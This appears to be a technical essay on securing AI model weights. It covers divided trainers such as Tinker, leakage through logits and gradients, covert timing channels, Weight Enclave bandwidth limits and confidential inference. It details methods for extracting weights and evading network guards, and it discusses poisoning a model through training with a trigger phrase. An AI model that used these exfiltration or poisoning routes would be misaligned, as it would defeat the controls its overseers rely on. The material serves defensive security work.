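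An attacker in this setting can copy the exposed layers, fill the gaps with layers from a publicly available model, and train the combination on the protected model's outputs. Zhang and colleagues found that the existing schemes were vulnerable to this attack. Protecting more layers helped but slowed the model, and the best compromise varied by model and dataset, so developers couldn't choose it reliably in advance.

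The TEESlice scheme sets the division before training. It starts with a public model, leaves those weights unchanged and puts everything learned from private data into small added pieces, which stay in the protected hardware. It reportedly matches the security of protecting the whole model, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier schemes. This suits a company that adapts a public model, but not a developer whose whole model is secret.

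Zhang and colleagues tested models that had close public relatives, while a thief attacking a frontier language model may find no public layers that fit into its gaps. But hiding layers gives little protection if the model can nearly do without them, because the exposed layers would already be most of what the thief wanted. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that they could delete up to half the layers of some open models, with a little retraining, before scores on question-answering tests fell sharply.

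The hidden layers aren't safe either if an attacker controls the software around them, because that software supplies each layer's input and receives its output. Much of a language model consists of matrix multiplications, *y* = *Wx*. If *x* has *d* numbers, then *d* independent inputs and their outputs determine every weight in *W*, apart from rounding errors. An attacker who can choose the inputs can send a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, and the output is a column of the matrix. Hiding several layers together makes the calculation harder because they include nonlinear steps, but their inputs and outputs still give the attacker much more precise information than a chosen token would.

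The boundary therefore has to enclose the whole calculation from token IDs to the next token. This puts the numerical libraries, GPU code and GPU driver on the same side as the weights.

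## Dividing a trainer

The company that runs an inference server can decide which code handles the weights and then leave that code alone for months. But training code changes every day as researchers try new losses and optimizers, and nobody has time to review each change as closely as OpenSSH's developers review the monitor. Much of this code also computes directly on the weights, which a trainer overwrites at every step and an inference server only reads.

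Most training software does not separate the researcher's code from the weights. *Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) explains that PyTorch and JAX, two widely used libraries, normally run an identical copy of the user's program on every machine with accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). The program has the weights in its own memory, so one more line of code can save them to disk. According to an informed guess in Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at frontier AI companies use scripts that run on machines with access to the weights.

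### Which code needs the weights

| Training code | What it needs from the model | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Nothing | Outside |
| Rewards | The model's answers | Outside |
| Learning-rate schedules and logging | The loss and a few statistics | Outside |
| Custom losses | Log-probabilities | Outside, at a price |
| Optimizers | All gradients and weights | Beside the weights |
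| Architecture changes | The whole calculation | Beside the weights |
| Interpretability | Internal activations, often gradients | Mostly beside the weights |

Reward computation is the most useful part to move out of the trainer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For programming tasks, the reward function usually runs the program the model has just written. Running that code near the weights is risky, and the trainer needs only the score. A learning-rate schedule is just as easy to move, because it sends the trainer one number per step.

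To run outside the trainer, an optimizer would have to receive a gradient as large as the weights at every step and send back an equally large update. That would be slow. It would also be pointless, because an optimizer that knew the starting values and every update could add them up to get the weights.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. They read its activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next, and often change some of them to see how this affects the answer. Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, considers interpretability the main kind of research that needs direct access to the strongest models. It suggests that researchers can study optimizers, pre-training and speed on small models or on early, weak versions of large ones.

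Results from small models don't always hold for large ones, so somebody eventually has to run the new code on the valuable weights. But the company then needs to review only the changes that worked, instead of every experiment. Redwood argues that even if a tenth of researchers still needed direct access, security staff could concentrate on that tenth.

### Tinker

The AI company Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a service for fine-tuning language models, in October 2025. The customer writes a training script that runs on an ordinary computer without a GPU. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the script contains the data, the loss function and the training loop, while the service runs the model on its own GPUs.

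Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that an inference server can load on top of a model. For a weight matrix *W*, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so the layer computes *Wx* + *BAx*. Training changes only *A* and *B*.

The customer's script uses a short list of calls. *TrainingClient*, a reference page for the service, describes them in detail. The last column compares each call with the request types in OpenSSH.

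| Call | What the script sends | What comes back | OpenSSH counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| `forward` | Tokens and the name of a loss | The loss and log-probabilities | Informational |
| `sample` | A prompt and settings | New tokens | Informational |
| `save_state` | A name | The path of a stored checkpoint | Capability |
| `forward_backward` | Tokens and the name of a loss | The loss and other outputs | None |
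| `optim_step` | The learning rate and a few other numbers | A confirmation | None |
| `save_weights_external` | A name | The path of files to download | None |

The path that `save_state` returns gives weaker protection than the file descriptors that OpenSSH's monitor hands out. A descriptor works only in the process that received it, but anyone can write down a path, so the service has to check which accounts may use the path. This design has no counterpart to OpenSSH's change of identity because the script never gains more rights.

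The Tinker calls that matter most have no counterpart in OpenSSH. OpenSSH's host key does not change during a session, and no request returns it. In Tinker, `forward_backward` computes a gradient and adds it to a running total, and `optim_step` uses the total to change the adapter. The untrusted part is therefore supposed to change some of the weights.

Strict ordering also helps less than it does in OpenSSH. A training script may add up gradients from any number of batches before each optimizer step, and it repeats the cycle thousands of times.

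Customers can download what they have trained. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* describes separate kinds of checkpoint for continuing training, sampling and downloading. For downloads, the customer gets a temporary web address for each file. According to an earlier guide, Thinking Machines' *Downloading Weights*, the download contains the adapter's weights and configuration. Customers can then merge the adapter with a public copy of the original model.

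Thinking Machines built Tinker for convenience. The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the first customers as researchers who wanted to avoid the cost and complexity of managing GPUs. The company later added security features that business customers wanted, including an audit log and role-based permissions.

Soon after the launch, Redwood inferred that such a service could protect secret weights. Thinking Machines had given Redwood early access in return for bug reports. The inference is reasonable, since a script that never shares a machine with the weights can't simply copy them. But anyone can download the weights of Tinker's models elsewhere, so nobody has had much reason to try to extract them through its calls. A year without a known theft is therefore almost no evidence about how well Tinker would protect a secret model.

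Thinking Machines also says that frontier companies use the same kind of interface internally. The claim is compatible with Redwood's 90% guess, because a company can offer its researchers such an interface and still let them open the weight files.

### How a custom loss stays outside

A service could let researchers define their own losses by accepting a Python function and running it on the GPU machines. That would bring back the flaw that Oligo found in inference servers, where a message between processes could contain code. Tinker never receives the function. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* sets out how the script and the service share the work:

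1. The script prepares the tokens.
2. The service runs a forward pass and returns the log-probabilities of the target tokens.
3. The script calculates its loss from them.
4. The script works out how the loss changes with each log-probability.
5. The service receives these numbers and uses them to compute the gradient for the weights.

This gives exactly the right gradient because of the chain rule. Let *L* be the loss, *ℓₜ* the log-probability of token *t*, and *θ* the weights being trained. Then

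*∂L/∂θ* = Σ (*∂L/∂ℓₜ*)(*∂ℓₜ/∂θ*), summed over all the tokens.

The script can calculate the first factor, which the service then treats as a fixed number *gₜ*. The simpler loss Σ *gₜℓₜ* has the same gradient, and the service can differentiate it using only its ordinary machinery.

Suppose a researcher wants to minimize the sum of the squared log-probabilities, and two tokens have log-probabilities *ℓ₁* = −0.5 and *ℓ₂* = −2. The loss is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, and its derivatives with respect to *ℓ₁* and *ℓ₂* are −1 and −4. The service receives only those two derivatives, not the researcher's formula, and computes the gradient of −*ℓ₁* − 4*ℓ₂*.

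The loss can compare several answers at once, as in Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. It can also consider only a few candidate tokens, such as the letters A to D in a multiple-choice question. It cannot depend on activations inside the model, because the script never receives them.

A custom loss requires a second forward pass. Thinking Machines says this takes 1.5 times the computation of a built-in loss and up to 3 times as long. The 1.5 figure fits LoRA, where the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass because the trainer doesn't compute gradients for the original weights. In full training, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so an extra forward pass should add only about a third. The longer wait comes from the way Tinker schedules its work, and a different service might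 reduce it.

Researchers can avoid the overhead when the service adds the loss they need to its own list. Thinking Machines' *What's new* describes one such addition, a loss that keeps reinforcement learning stable, and a new optimizer called Dimuon. Customers select Dimuon when they start a run and can't switch later. This arrangement is workable for code that must run beside the weights. The service's developers write and check the code, and researchers choose it by name. A researcher with a new idea has to wait for the service to add it or test it on a small public model.

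### Remote controllers

Other systems had moved the user's script away from the accelerators before Tinker, for different reasons. Barham and colleagues designed Pathways at Google so that one program could direct thousands of TPUs, Google's own accelerators, and many users could share them. The script runs in a client, which sends work to the machines over the data center's network. This network is typically about ten times slower than the connection inside a machine.

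Pathways hides the delay by sending instructions ahead of time. The shape and size of each result are usually known in advance, so the system can prepare the next calculation before the previous one finishes. In tests by Barham and colleagues on 2,048 TPUs, Pathways matched the speed of systems that run the user's program on every machine. Moving the script away therefore doesn't have to slow training down. This works less well for Tinker's custom losses, because the script can't calculate the loss's derivatives until the log-probabilities arrive.

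Pathways was not designed to guard against a malicious script. The client handles large arrays by reference, without holding their values in its own memory, but users can define their own calculations and print the results, so a script could define one that returns the weights. PyTorch Monarch, which Meta's developers announced in 2025, also lets a single script direct many GPUs. Its users write Python classes that Monarch runs on the GPU machines, which puts user code back on the machines that hold the weights.

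*DLBOX* (Hur, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does treat the script as hostile, although its aim is to protect training data. In the paper's example, a hospital lets a start-up train a model on its scans but not copy them. The start-up's script runs in one process, and the data stay in another, inside a virtual machine whose memory the hardware encrypts. When the script requests a calculation on the data, it receives only a reference to the result.

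Each such request took about 3 milliseconds, which is noticeable when someone is trying out code line by line. In real training runs, one request starts a long calculation, so the slowdown averaged only 4%. It reached 38% for one very small model and was about 2% for language models of up to 1.3 gigabytes.

DLBOX's design could also protect weights, but it would have to withhold the trained model, which is the only thing DLBOX releases. The design keeps PyTorch on the protected side and assumes that the system's own code has no exploitable errors, so it confines the researcher's script but leaves the trusted code base large.

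### How much data crosses the boundary

Tinker's interface is narrow partly because it returns log-probabilities for chosen tokens instead of the full logits. The table assumes a training step on 4 million tokens, with a vocabulary of 128,000 and a model whose layers are 16,384 numbers wide. Its last column also assumes a connection of 100 gigabits per second.

| What leaves the weight holder in one step | Size | Time to send |
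|---|---|---|
| One log-probability per token, 4 bytes each | 16 MB | 1.3 milliseconds |
| The 20 likeliest tokens at each position, 8 bytes each | 640 MB | 51 milliseconds |
| Activations of one layer, 2 bytes per number | 131 GB | 10 seconds |
| Full logits, 2 bytes each | 1 TB | 82 seconds |

These times matter only if they are long compared with a training step. Training needs roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with 405 billion weights needs about 10¹⁹ operations for this step. If 16,000 GPUs each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the step takes about 1.5 seconds. Log-probabilities would hardly slow it, but full logits would leave the GPUs waiting for most of the run.

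The large items are also the ones that could leak the model's weights. One training step would supply 244 times as many complete logit vectors as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues' attack needs to recover the last layer up to a change of coordinates. Activations are worse, because a script that can see both the input and the output of a matrix multiplication can solve for the whole matrix from 16,384 tokens, or 0.4% of the batch.

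An attacker who also controls the weight holder could steal the weights through even the smallest item in the table, by disguising them as log-probabilities and sending 16 megabytes in each step. At 1.5 seconds per step, all 810 gigabytes would leave in about 51,000 steps, or 21 hours. A built-in loss avoids this if the service returns only the total loss, which takes four bytes per step. A company with secret weights therefore has reason to allow custom losses only when researchers request an exception, even though Tinker offers them to everybody.

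### What gradients reveal

Tinker's documentation is not entirely clear about whether gradients leave the service. The reference page lists them among the results of `forward_backward`, while Thinking Machines' overview says that the service computes and accumulates them. This matters if the model is secret, because a gradient contains much more information than an answer.

Milli, Schmidt, Dragan and Hardt showed this in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019) for small networks with one hidden layer, in which each hidden unit is either off or passes on a weighted sum of the inputs. The attacker chooses an input and receives the gradient of the output with respect to that input, which some companies might offer as an explanation of the model's decision. The gradient changes only when a hidden unit switches on or off, and it then jumps by that unit's weights multiplied by the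 strength of its connection to the output.

An attacker can therefore search along a line of inputs for the jumps and, at each one, subtract the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other. One subtraction gives all of a unit's incoming weights up to a common factor, so the number of queries doesn't grow with the size of the input. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had only outputs, so they estimated such derivatives from tiny changes to the input, which is much harder than using the gradient itself.

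Training produces gradients for the weights instead of the inputs, but these also leak information about the weights. If a layer computes *y* = *Wx*, and *δ* is the derivative of the loss with respect to *y*, then the gradient for *W* from one token is *δxᵀ*. The backward pass sends *Wᵀδ* to the previous layer, where it becomes part of that layer's gradient. Someone who sees the gradients of both layers gets *δ* and *Wᵀδ*, apart from scaling and the nonlinear step between them, and enough such pairs determine *W*.

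Keeping the gradients inside the service doesn't solve the problem if customers can download the adapter. Hur and colleagues point out that an attacker can recover a gradient by comparing two versions of a model that are one training step apart. Tinker's standard optimizer, Adam, normally makes this harder, because it rescales each number. On the first step, it changes a weight with gradient *g* by

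−*ηg* / (|*g*| + *ε*),

where *η* is the learning rate. Usually *ε* is tiny, so the change is close to either *η* or −*η* and reveals little more than the sign of *g*. But Tinker's customers can set *ε* themselves. If they make it much larger than the gradients, the change is almost exactly proportional to *g*, and a download before and after the step gives them the gradient.

The small size of an adapter limits each leak. A 16,384 × 16,384 matrix contains about 268 million numbers, while an adapter for it with an inner dimension of 32 contains about 1 million. An attacker would need at least 256 downloads to collect as many numbers as the matrix contains. A practical attack might need far more, or might fail, because the adapter records only a compressed version of each gradient.

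A company using such a service internally can remove the download call, since its researchers can sample from the model through the service and don't need the adapter file. A script could still leak information about the weights, though more slowly, by taking a small training step on one token and measuring how another token's log-probability changes. Each measurement gives one number, approximately the inner product of two gradients multiplied by the learning rate. It is an open question whether anyone could recover a large model's weights from such numbers.

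The precautions are harder to apply to services that train all the weights, because a checkpoint downloaded from full training would contain the weights that are meant to stay secret. Fireworks AI and the training server described in Together AI's *API Reference* both offer full training as an alternative to LoRA.

### Debugging widens the interface

Researchers need to know why a run failed, and finding out often requires looking inside the model. Hur and colleagues found that their strict separation hid error messages and prevented developers from looking at individual samples. They therefore let the data's owner release a limited number of results that break the rules, and suggest allowing tens to hundreds of samples.

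A limit of this kind would protect weights better than it protects scans. Each released scan is a complete loss to the hospital, but 100 activation vectors provide less than 1% of what an attacker needs to solve for a matrix of width 16,384. The limit has to apply to the model as a whole, because 164 researchers who each received 100 vectors would together have enough.

Interfaces also tend to grow. In January 2026, Thinking Machines' *API Reference* listed two options for returning log-probabilities with a sample. By November, the company's *SamplingClient* listed several more. Customers can now request the log-probabilities of any tokens at each position in a prompt. The service limits how many tokens one request may name to control the cost, but a customer could cover the whole vocabulary with repeated requests.

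The new option makes it easy to rebuild the logits for the last-layer attack, without the logit bias that Carlini, Paleka and colleagues had to use. It is harmless for open models and useful for evaluating them, but a company that adopts such an interface for secret weights can't simply copy all its features.

Some services that imitate Tinker return more than it does. The server documented by AgentScope reports the average size of the gradient and of the update. These few numbers per step help researchers notice an unstable run but reveal very little. Fireworks AI lets custom losses use a model's hidden states, either the last one or an average over the text. For a one-token prompt, the average is the hidden state itself. If that state is the input to the last layer, an attacker who also had the logits could solve for the layer exactly, rather than only up to an unknown change of coordinates.

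Inspecting the output of code that must run beside the weights is a poor safeguard. Hur and colleagues found that if a data owner checks only that an outgoing file has the format of a trained model, an attacker could hide up to 17,060 of 60,000 small images in it. An attacker could hide weights in a chart or log from an interpretability experiment in the same way, though a small file can't hold many of them.

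### Corrupting what the model learns

The untrusted part chooses the training data, rewards and losses, so an attacker who controls it can teach the model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Every request would be valid, and the weight holder would carry it out correctly. The training script can do serious harm without seeing a weight, so it is not untrusted code in Bernstein's strict sense.

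Redwood raises a version of this problem, in which researchers use the interface to train bad behaviour that monitoring misses, and is unsure whether anyone can prevent or detect this. DLBOX's rules would not help much. They require the trainer to treat every sample equally, which stops a script from singling out a few samples, but a script could follow them and still train on a data set that is poisoned throughout.

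A divided trainer at least provides a complete record, because all training goes through a few calls. The service can store every batch, loss and setting, so investigators can repeat a suspicious run. Researchers who run their own programs on the machines that hold the weights can train and use a model without leaving such a record.

LoRA also limits the damage, since a bad run spoils one adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. Full training changes the original weights, so the service has to keep earlier checkpoints where the script can't overwrite them. Tinker's `save_state` has an option to replace an existing checkpoint of the same name, which is convenient for researchers but could let a compromised script overwrite a good checkpoint. Someone outside the script's control should test the trained model before deciding whether to release it to users.

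## Confining all the code that handles weights

Splitting an inference server or a trainer still leaves the numerical libraries, the GPU code, the driver and much of the researchers' own code with access to the weights. An alternative approach accepts this and keeps the stack in one piece. It assumes that any part of the stack may be hostile and controls what leaves the machine or the building. The defender no longer has to find every bug in PyTorch, but does have to know every route by which data can leave and decide how much to allow through each.

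### A guard on the network card

Lee and colleagues built IOValve for customers who rent whole machines in the cloud to process secret data. The researchers treat all the software on the rented machine as hostile, including its operating system. IOValve's guard runs on the machine's only network device, a data processing unit (DPU), which is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system.

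The DPU first proves cryptographically which software it is running, a step called attestation. The customer then sends it encryption keys and a system image, and the DPU resets the main machine and starts it from that image. From then on, the DPU blocks all traffic except to the customer's computers and a fixed list of partner machines, and it encrypts everything it lets through.

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its timing. A hostile library that can't open a connection could still delay legitimate traffic in a pattern, with a long gap for a 1 and a short gap for a 0. Someone who controls a switch in the data center could read the pattern. Lee and colleagues showed that such a covert channel is easy to create. When they kept the main machine's memory busy, an ordinary network message took 8.75 microseconds instead of 6.06.

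IOValve removes the pattern by sending packets of one size at fixed intervals. When the machine has nothing to send, the DPU sends dummy data, which looks the same once encrypted. The DPU also copies outgoing data into its own memory first, so the network hardware never waits for the main machine's memory. With IOValve, the memory test changed the delay only from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds. Flooding the link between the machine and its card raised the delay by 20% on an ordinary system and by less than 1% with IOValve.

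The guard is just under 2,000 lines of C. It accepts only messages of a fixed size from fixed places in memory, a much simpler interface than the 20 or so request types of OpenSSH's monitor. That count excludes Linux and the vendor's libraries on the DPU, which are also part of the trusted code base. But hostile code never runs on the DPU's processor, so attacks like Spectre, which depend on sharing a processor, don't work.

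| Test | Effect of IOValve |
|---|---|
| Network throughput alone | 16.8–39.1% lower |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion weights) | 2.1–4.1% longer |
| Batch inference, Llama 3 8B, at the fastest batch size | 1.4% fewer tokens per second |
| Batch inference, all batch sizes from 1 to 50 | 0.2–8.5% fewer tokens per second |

PyTorch ran without changes, and the slower network hardly matters when the machines spend most of their time computing. However, Lee and colleagues used only two machines with one older GPU each. Faster GPUs finish their calculations sooner and may spend more of their time waiting for the network. The inference test also ran without the cached attention state that real servers depend on, so the 1.4% is only a rough guide to a modern cluster.

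### Who receives the output

IOValve protects a customer who also receives the results. If a hostile library hides the customer's records in a fine-tuned model, the DPU encrypts the model and delivers it to that same customer.

A company that sells access to its model, by contrast, sends answers to strangers, some of whom may work for the attacker. A hostile library in the server could write pieces of the weights into the answers for one of those accounts, and IOValve would encrypt and deliver them on schedule. Sending packets at fixed intervals limits the rate, but the link in the tests could carry 100 gigabits per second, enough to send a terabyte in 80 seconds.

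The design fits training better, because the machines in a training run mostly exchange data with one another. Lee and colleagues say it is less suitable for chatbots. The length of a conversation is hard to predict, so fixed-size packets would have to be large and would often contain mostly padding. Even a trainer sends logs to researchers' computers and passes the model's answers to reward code. The company may not trust either destination, so it has to limit both how much data leaves and where it goes.

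### Weight Enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues make that limit the last line of defence in their draft standard, version 0.1 of March 2026. A company that follows the draft keeps its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. That network includes the Weight Enclaves, which contain every system that needs direct access to the weights, whether for training, inference or interpretability. Each enclave is in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

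An enclave may run only minimal software, and staff must test and cryptographically sign every program before it is installed. Interactive coding is forbidden. The GPUs also check signatures, including those on the small programs that carry out individual operations.

Signing establishes who approved a program, but it doesn't make the program safe. A signed copy of PyTorch has the same bugs as an unsigned one, and Linux distributions shipped the XZ backdoor in their own packages. The draft therefore also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Monitoring software might miss weights disguised as ordinary text, but a line limited to 4 kilobytes per second would still slow their transfer.

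The draft gives no figure for the limit. Companies are to choose one that makes stealing the weights take longer than a thief would accept. This assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and the draft calls for other controls where they aren't.

Any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, which is a serious obstacle to training one model in several places. Sending a single gradient for a model with 405 billion weights at 4 kilobytes per second would take more than six years. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some reinforcement learning might work with one exchange a day by physical media, but they list the problem as an open question.

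### How long a terabyte takes to leave

If the weights take up *M* bytes and the limit is *C* bytes per second, a thief who uses the whole capacity needs *M*/*C* seconds. For one terabyte, the answer depends mainly on what the enclave normally sends:

| Permitted output | Rate | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens per second, 4 bytes each | 4 kB/s | 7.9 years |
| 1 million tokens per second, 4 bytes each | 4 MB/s | 2.9 days |
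| 1,000 tokens per second with full logits, 256 kB each | 256 MB/s | 65 minutes |

The last row assumes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes for each logit. Returning logits makes the theft 64,000 times faster, and the logits also leak information about the last layer.

A million tokens per second is enough for 10,000 simultaneous answers at 100 tokens per second each. A limit high enough for this much traffic doesn't protect the weights for long. A limit protects them much better when a model has few users, as in the draft's main example, a company whose models do most of its AI research internally.

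A thief who used the entire output capacity would turn every answer into nonsense, and people would notice. Using only 1% of a million tokens per second would be less conspicuous, but would stretch the theft from 2.9 days to about nine and a half months. That delay protects the weights only if someone would notice a faster theft, and the hardware limit was meant to avoid relying on detection.

The limit also has to cover all copies of the model together. If ten enclaves hold the same weights, a thief who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each and get the full set in a tenth of the time.

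Seventeen bits are enough to encode any of 128,000 possible tokens, so hardware that sends each token in 17 bits instead of four bytes could carry the same traffic at about half the rate. The times in the first two rows would then rise to about 15 years and 5.4 days.

Compression helps the thief far more. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attacker could shrink stolen weights 16 to 100 times. The paper demonstrates the 16-fold figure on a small model and only suggests that large models would shrink further. A 16-fold reduction would cut the transfer time from 7.9 years to six months, and a 100-fold reduction would cut it to 29 days. To make the theft take five years at 100-fold compression, the limit would have to be about 63 bytes per second, or 16 four-byte tokens, which is slower than a chatbot normally writes a single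 answer.

A bandwidth limit of this kind works only because the weights are so large. At 4 kilobytes per second, a 2-kilobyte login key would be copied out in half a second. The limit also gives little protection to smaller secrets in an enclave. Copying out a one-gigabyte LoRA adapter would take 2.9 days, and source code or a written description of a new training method would take much less time.

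### Sending fewer bits

A company can lower the limit by sending less data out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's hidden reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, combining results, and keeping systems inside the enclave if they need large amounts of data. A strong model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, and weaker models outside would run it.

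Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, studied how far an answer can be compressed when the receiver has a weaker language model. In one method, the strong model rewrites its answer concisely. A program then encodes the text using the weaker model's predictions, with fewer bits for words that model rates as more likely. The method reduced answers to about 3% of their original size.

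If that held for all traffic, a service producing a million tokens per second could run under a limit about 30 times lower, and stealing a terabyte would take roughly three months instead of three days. The compression program doesn't have to be trustworthy either, because an attacker who takes it over can corrupt the answers or replace them with pieces of the weights, but the hardware still lets out no more bits than before.

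Rinberg and colleagues also tried sending only ten bits. Anthropic's small model Haiku generates a solution to a problem, then ten yes-or-no questions about that solution, and revises it using answers from the larger model Opus. The small model would run outside the boundary and produce the text that the user reads, so almost nothing from the large model would have to cross. Haiku's revised answers were correct on 7% to 72% of the problems that it had first got wrong and Opus could solve, depending on the benchmark.

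Most of that improvement did not come from Opus. Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own ten questions, and it did better on two of the eight benchmarks. Having Opus answer instead changed the share of corrected problems by between −4 and +9 percentage points. The concise rewriting looks more useful for now because it transmits an answer that the strong model wrote.

### Permitted operations in the wrong order

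Thiergart and colleagues want each GPU to protect its memory even from its host machine. Weights would arrive encrypted, and the GPU would decrypt them internally and block the host's processor from reading them. The host's operating system and much of the driver would then no longer be part of the trusted code base.

The host would still tell the GPU which signed operations to run. Suppose these include multiplying a weight matrix by a vector and copying a result back to the host, both of which inference needs. A compromised host that chooses the vectors can copy out the matrix one column at a time, as an attacker can when only some layers are protected. Both operations have valid signatures and work as intended. The draft calls this a composition attack and says current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

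It describes two possible remedies. The GPU's firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, much as OpenSSH's monitor accepts requests only in certain states. Or the company could restrict the GPU to fused kernels, which each perform a long series of operations as one program without giving the host the intermediate results. The company would have to verify that no kernel, alone or together with others, can leak the weights.

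Approved sequences need the cooperation of chip makers, who take years to change a design. Companies can write fused kernels without waiting for chip makers, but the work may be more complicated. Fused kernels suit an inference server better than a trainer, which would need new kernels whenever researchers changed the calculation.

Chips don't yet fully provide the underlying protection. According to the draft, the memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depends on protected software on the host's processor, and vendors don't claim their commercial products can withstand physical attacks.

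### Where unsigned research code runs

A model that writes its own experiments would produce far more code than anyone could review. The draft therefore lets unreviewed research code run outside the enclaves, in confined machines on the wider isolated network.

But many of those experiments need answers from the protected model, and some need to train it. They have to send requests to a signed program inside the enclave, which checks the requests and carries them out. The enclave therefore needs the same kind of interface as a divided inference server or trainer, with the code outside as the untrusted part and everything inside as the weight holder.

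The rate limit affects which requests the interface can offer. At 4 kilobytes per second, the 16 megabytes of log-probabilities from one large training step would take 67 minutes to send, while the step itself may take seconds. Under a strict limit, researchers who want custom losses would therefore have to get them signed and run them inside.

Interpretability is the hardest case because the draft places it in the enclave, where nobody may write code interactively. A researcher who sees one result and wants to try a slightly different analysis would have to submit new code for testing and signing. The company could sign a general analysis tool that takes instructions from outside, but if those instructions can express any calculation, they amount to unsigned code.

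The limit reduces the harm a bug in the interface can do. An attacker who exploits a bug in the program that checks requests can read the weights inside the enclave but can send them out only at the permitted rate. The attacker must then still get the weights off the isolated network.

### Confidential inference in someone else's data center

Many companies run their models on a cloud provider's machines, so they also have to protect the weights from the provider. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out a design for this.

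The design uses a trusted execution environment, a process or virtual machine whose memory the hardware protects even from the host's operating system. It releases the weights in several steps:

1. The model's owner stores the weights only in encrypted form.
2. The protected environment starts, and the hardware signs a fingerprint of the software in it, together with a fresh public key.
3. A key server compares the fingerprint with the approved one.
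4. If they match, the key server encrypts the key to the weights with that public key, so that only this environment can read it.
5. The program inside decrypts the weights and loads the model.

The model's owner can keep the weights from the cloud provider and customers. Customers can encrypt their prompts so that only the protected program can read them, not the cloud provider or the model's owner. All three still have to trust that program and the makers of the hardware.

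That program must be able to decrypt the weights, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit its source code. Each party should also be able to build the program independently and compare the result with the version in use, since a compromised build machine could add a backdoor that isn't in the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend starting from an empty system image and adding only the libraries that the program needs.

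These measures reduce the amount of code but don't remove the main risk. An attacker who exploits a bug in the program's input parsing, in PyTorch, or in the protected environment and its copy of the Linux kernel could run code inside that environment and get the plaintext weights. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the attack, because it describes the software that the machine loaded at the start, and the attacker takes control later.

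The host is another source of hostile input. The protected program depends on it for network access, so an attacker who controls the host can send malformed replies when the program looks up an address or contacts the key server. An ordinary server has to trust its own operating system anyway, so it has fewer attackers to defend against.

An attacker may also be able to bypass the current program. If the developers fix a bug but the key server still accepts the old version's fingerprint, the attacker can start that version and exploit the bug. Someone who takes over the administrator's account at the cloud provider could also change the key server's rules and decrypt the weights directly. At the two highest security levels, RAND therefore wants the protected environment to generate the key and never release it.

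### A sandbox inside the protected machine

Auditing the program works best if it rarely changes. Edgeless Systems, a company that offers confidential computing for AI, says in its version 1.0 documentation that reviewing every version of an inference server such as vLLM or Triton and including it in attestation would be impractical, because outside developers write these servers and update them often.

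Edgeless therefore puts the server in a second layer of confinement. Hardware protects the memory of the whole environment from the cloud provider. Inside that environment, the server runs in gVisor, a sandbox that handles most of a program's system calls itself instead of passing them to the kernel. The server can communicate only with the GPU and with a proxy that encrypts all outgoing data. Edgeless designed this to protect users' data, but it would also restrict how a compromised server could send out weights.

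The designs differ in whom they exclude and in what remains exposed when an attacker takes over the software that runs the model:

| Design | Whom it excludes | What an attacker inside can still do |
|---|---|---|
| IOValve | The cloud provider's software and the customer's own data-processing software | Hide data in results that go to the customer |
| Weight Enclaves | Everyone outside, including the company's unreviewed research code | Read the weights and send them out at the permitted rate |
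| Confidential inference | The cloud provider, and customers as far as the weights are concerned | Read weights and prompts and send them out through the host |
| Edgeless | The cloud provider, and the inference server as far as disk and network are concerned | Read weights and prompts and put them into answers |

In the last case, suppose an attacker sends vLLM an image that exploits its decoder. The attacker then controls a process whose memory holds the weights and other users' prompts. The process can't open a connection to the attacker's server, but it can put stolen data in the answer to the attacker's own request, which the proxy will encrypt and deliver. The proxy would have to limit the size of answers or check that they are plausible text, and even then a patient attacker could extract data a little at a time.

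The sandbox must also let the server use the GPU, which leaves the driver open to attack, as in Chrome's GPU process. In Edgeless's design, an attacker who compromised the kernel of the protected virtual machine could bypass both gVisor and the proxy. A limit enforced on a separate device, as in IOValve or a Weight Enclave, would still work.
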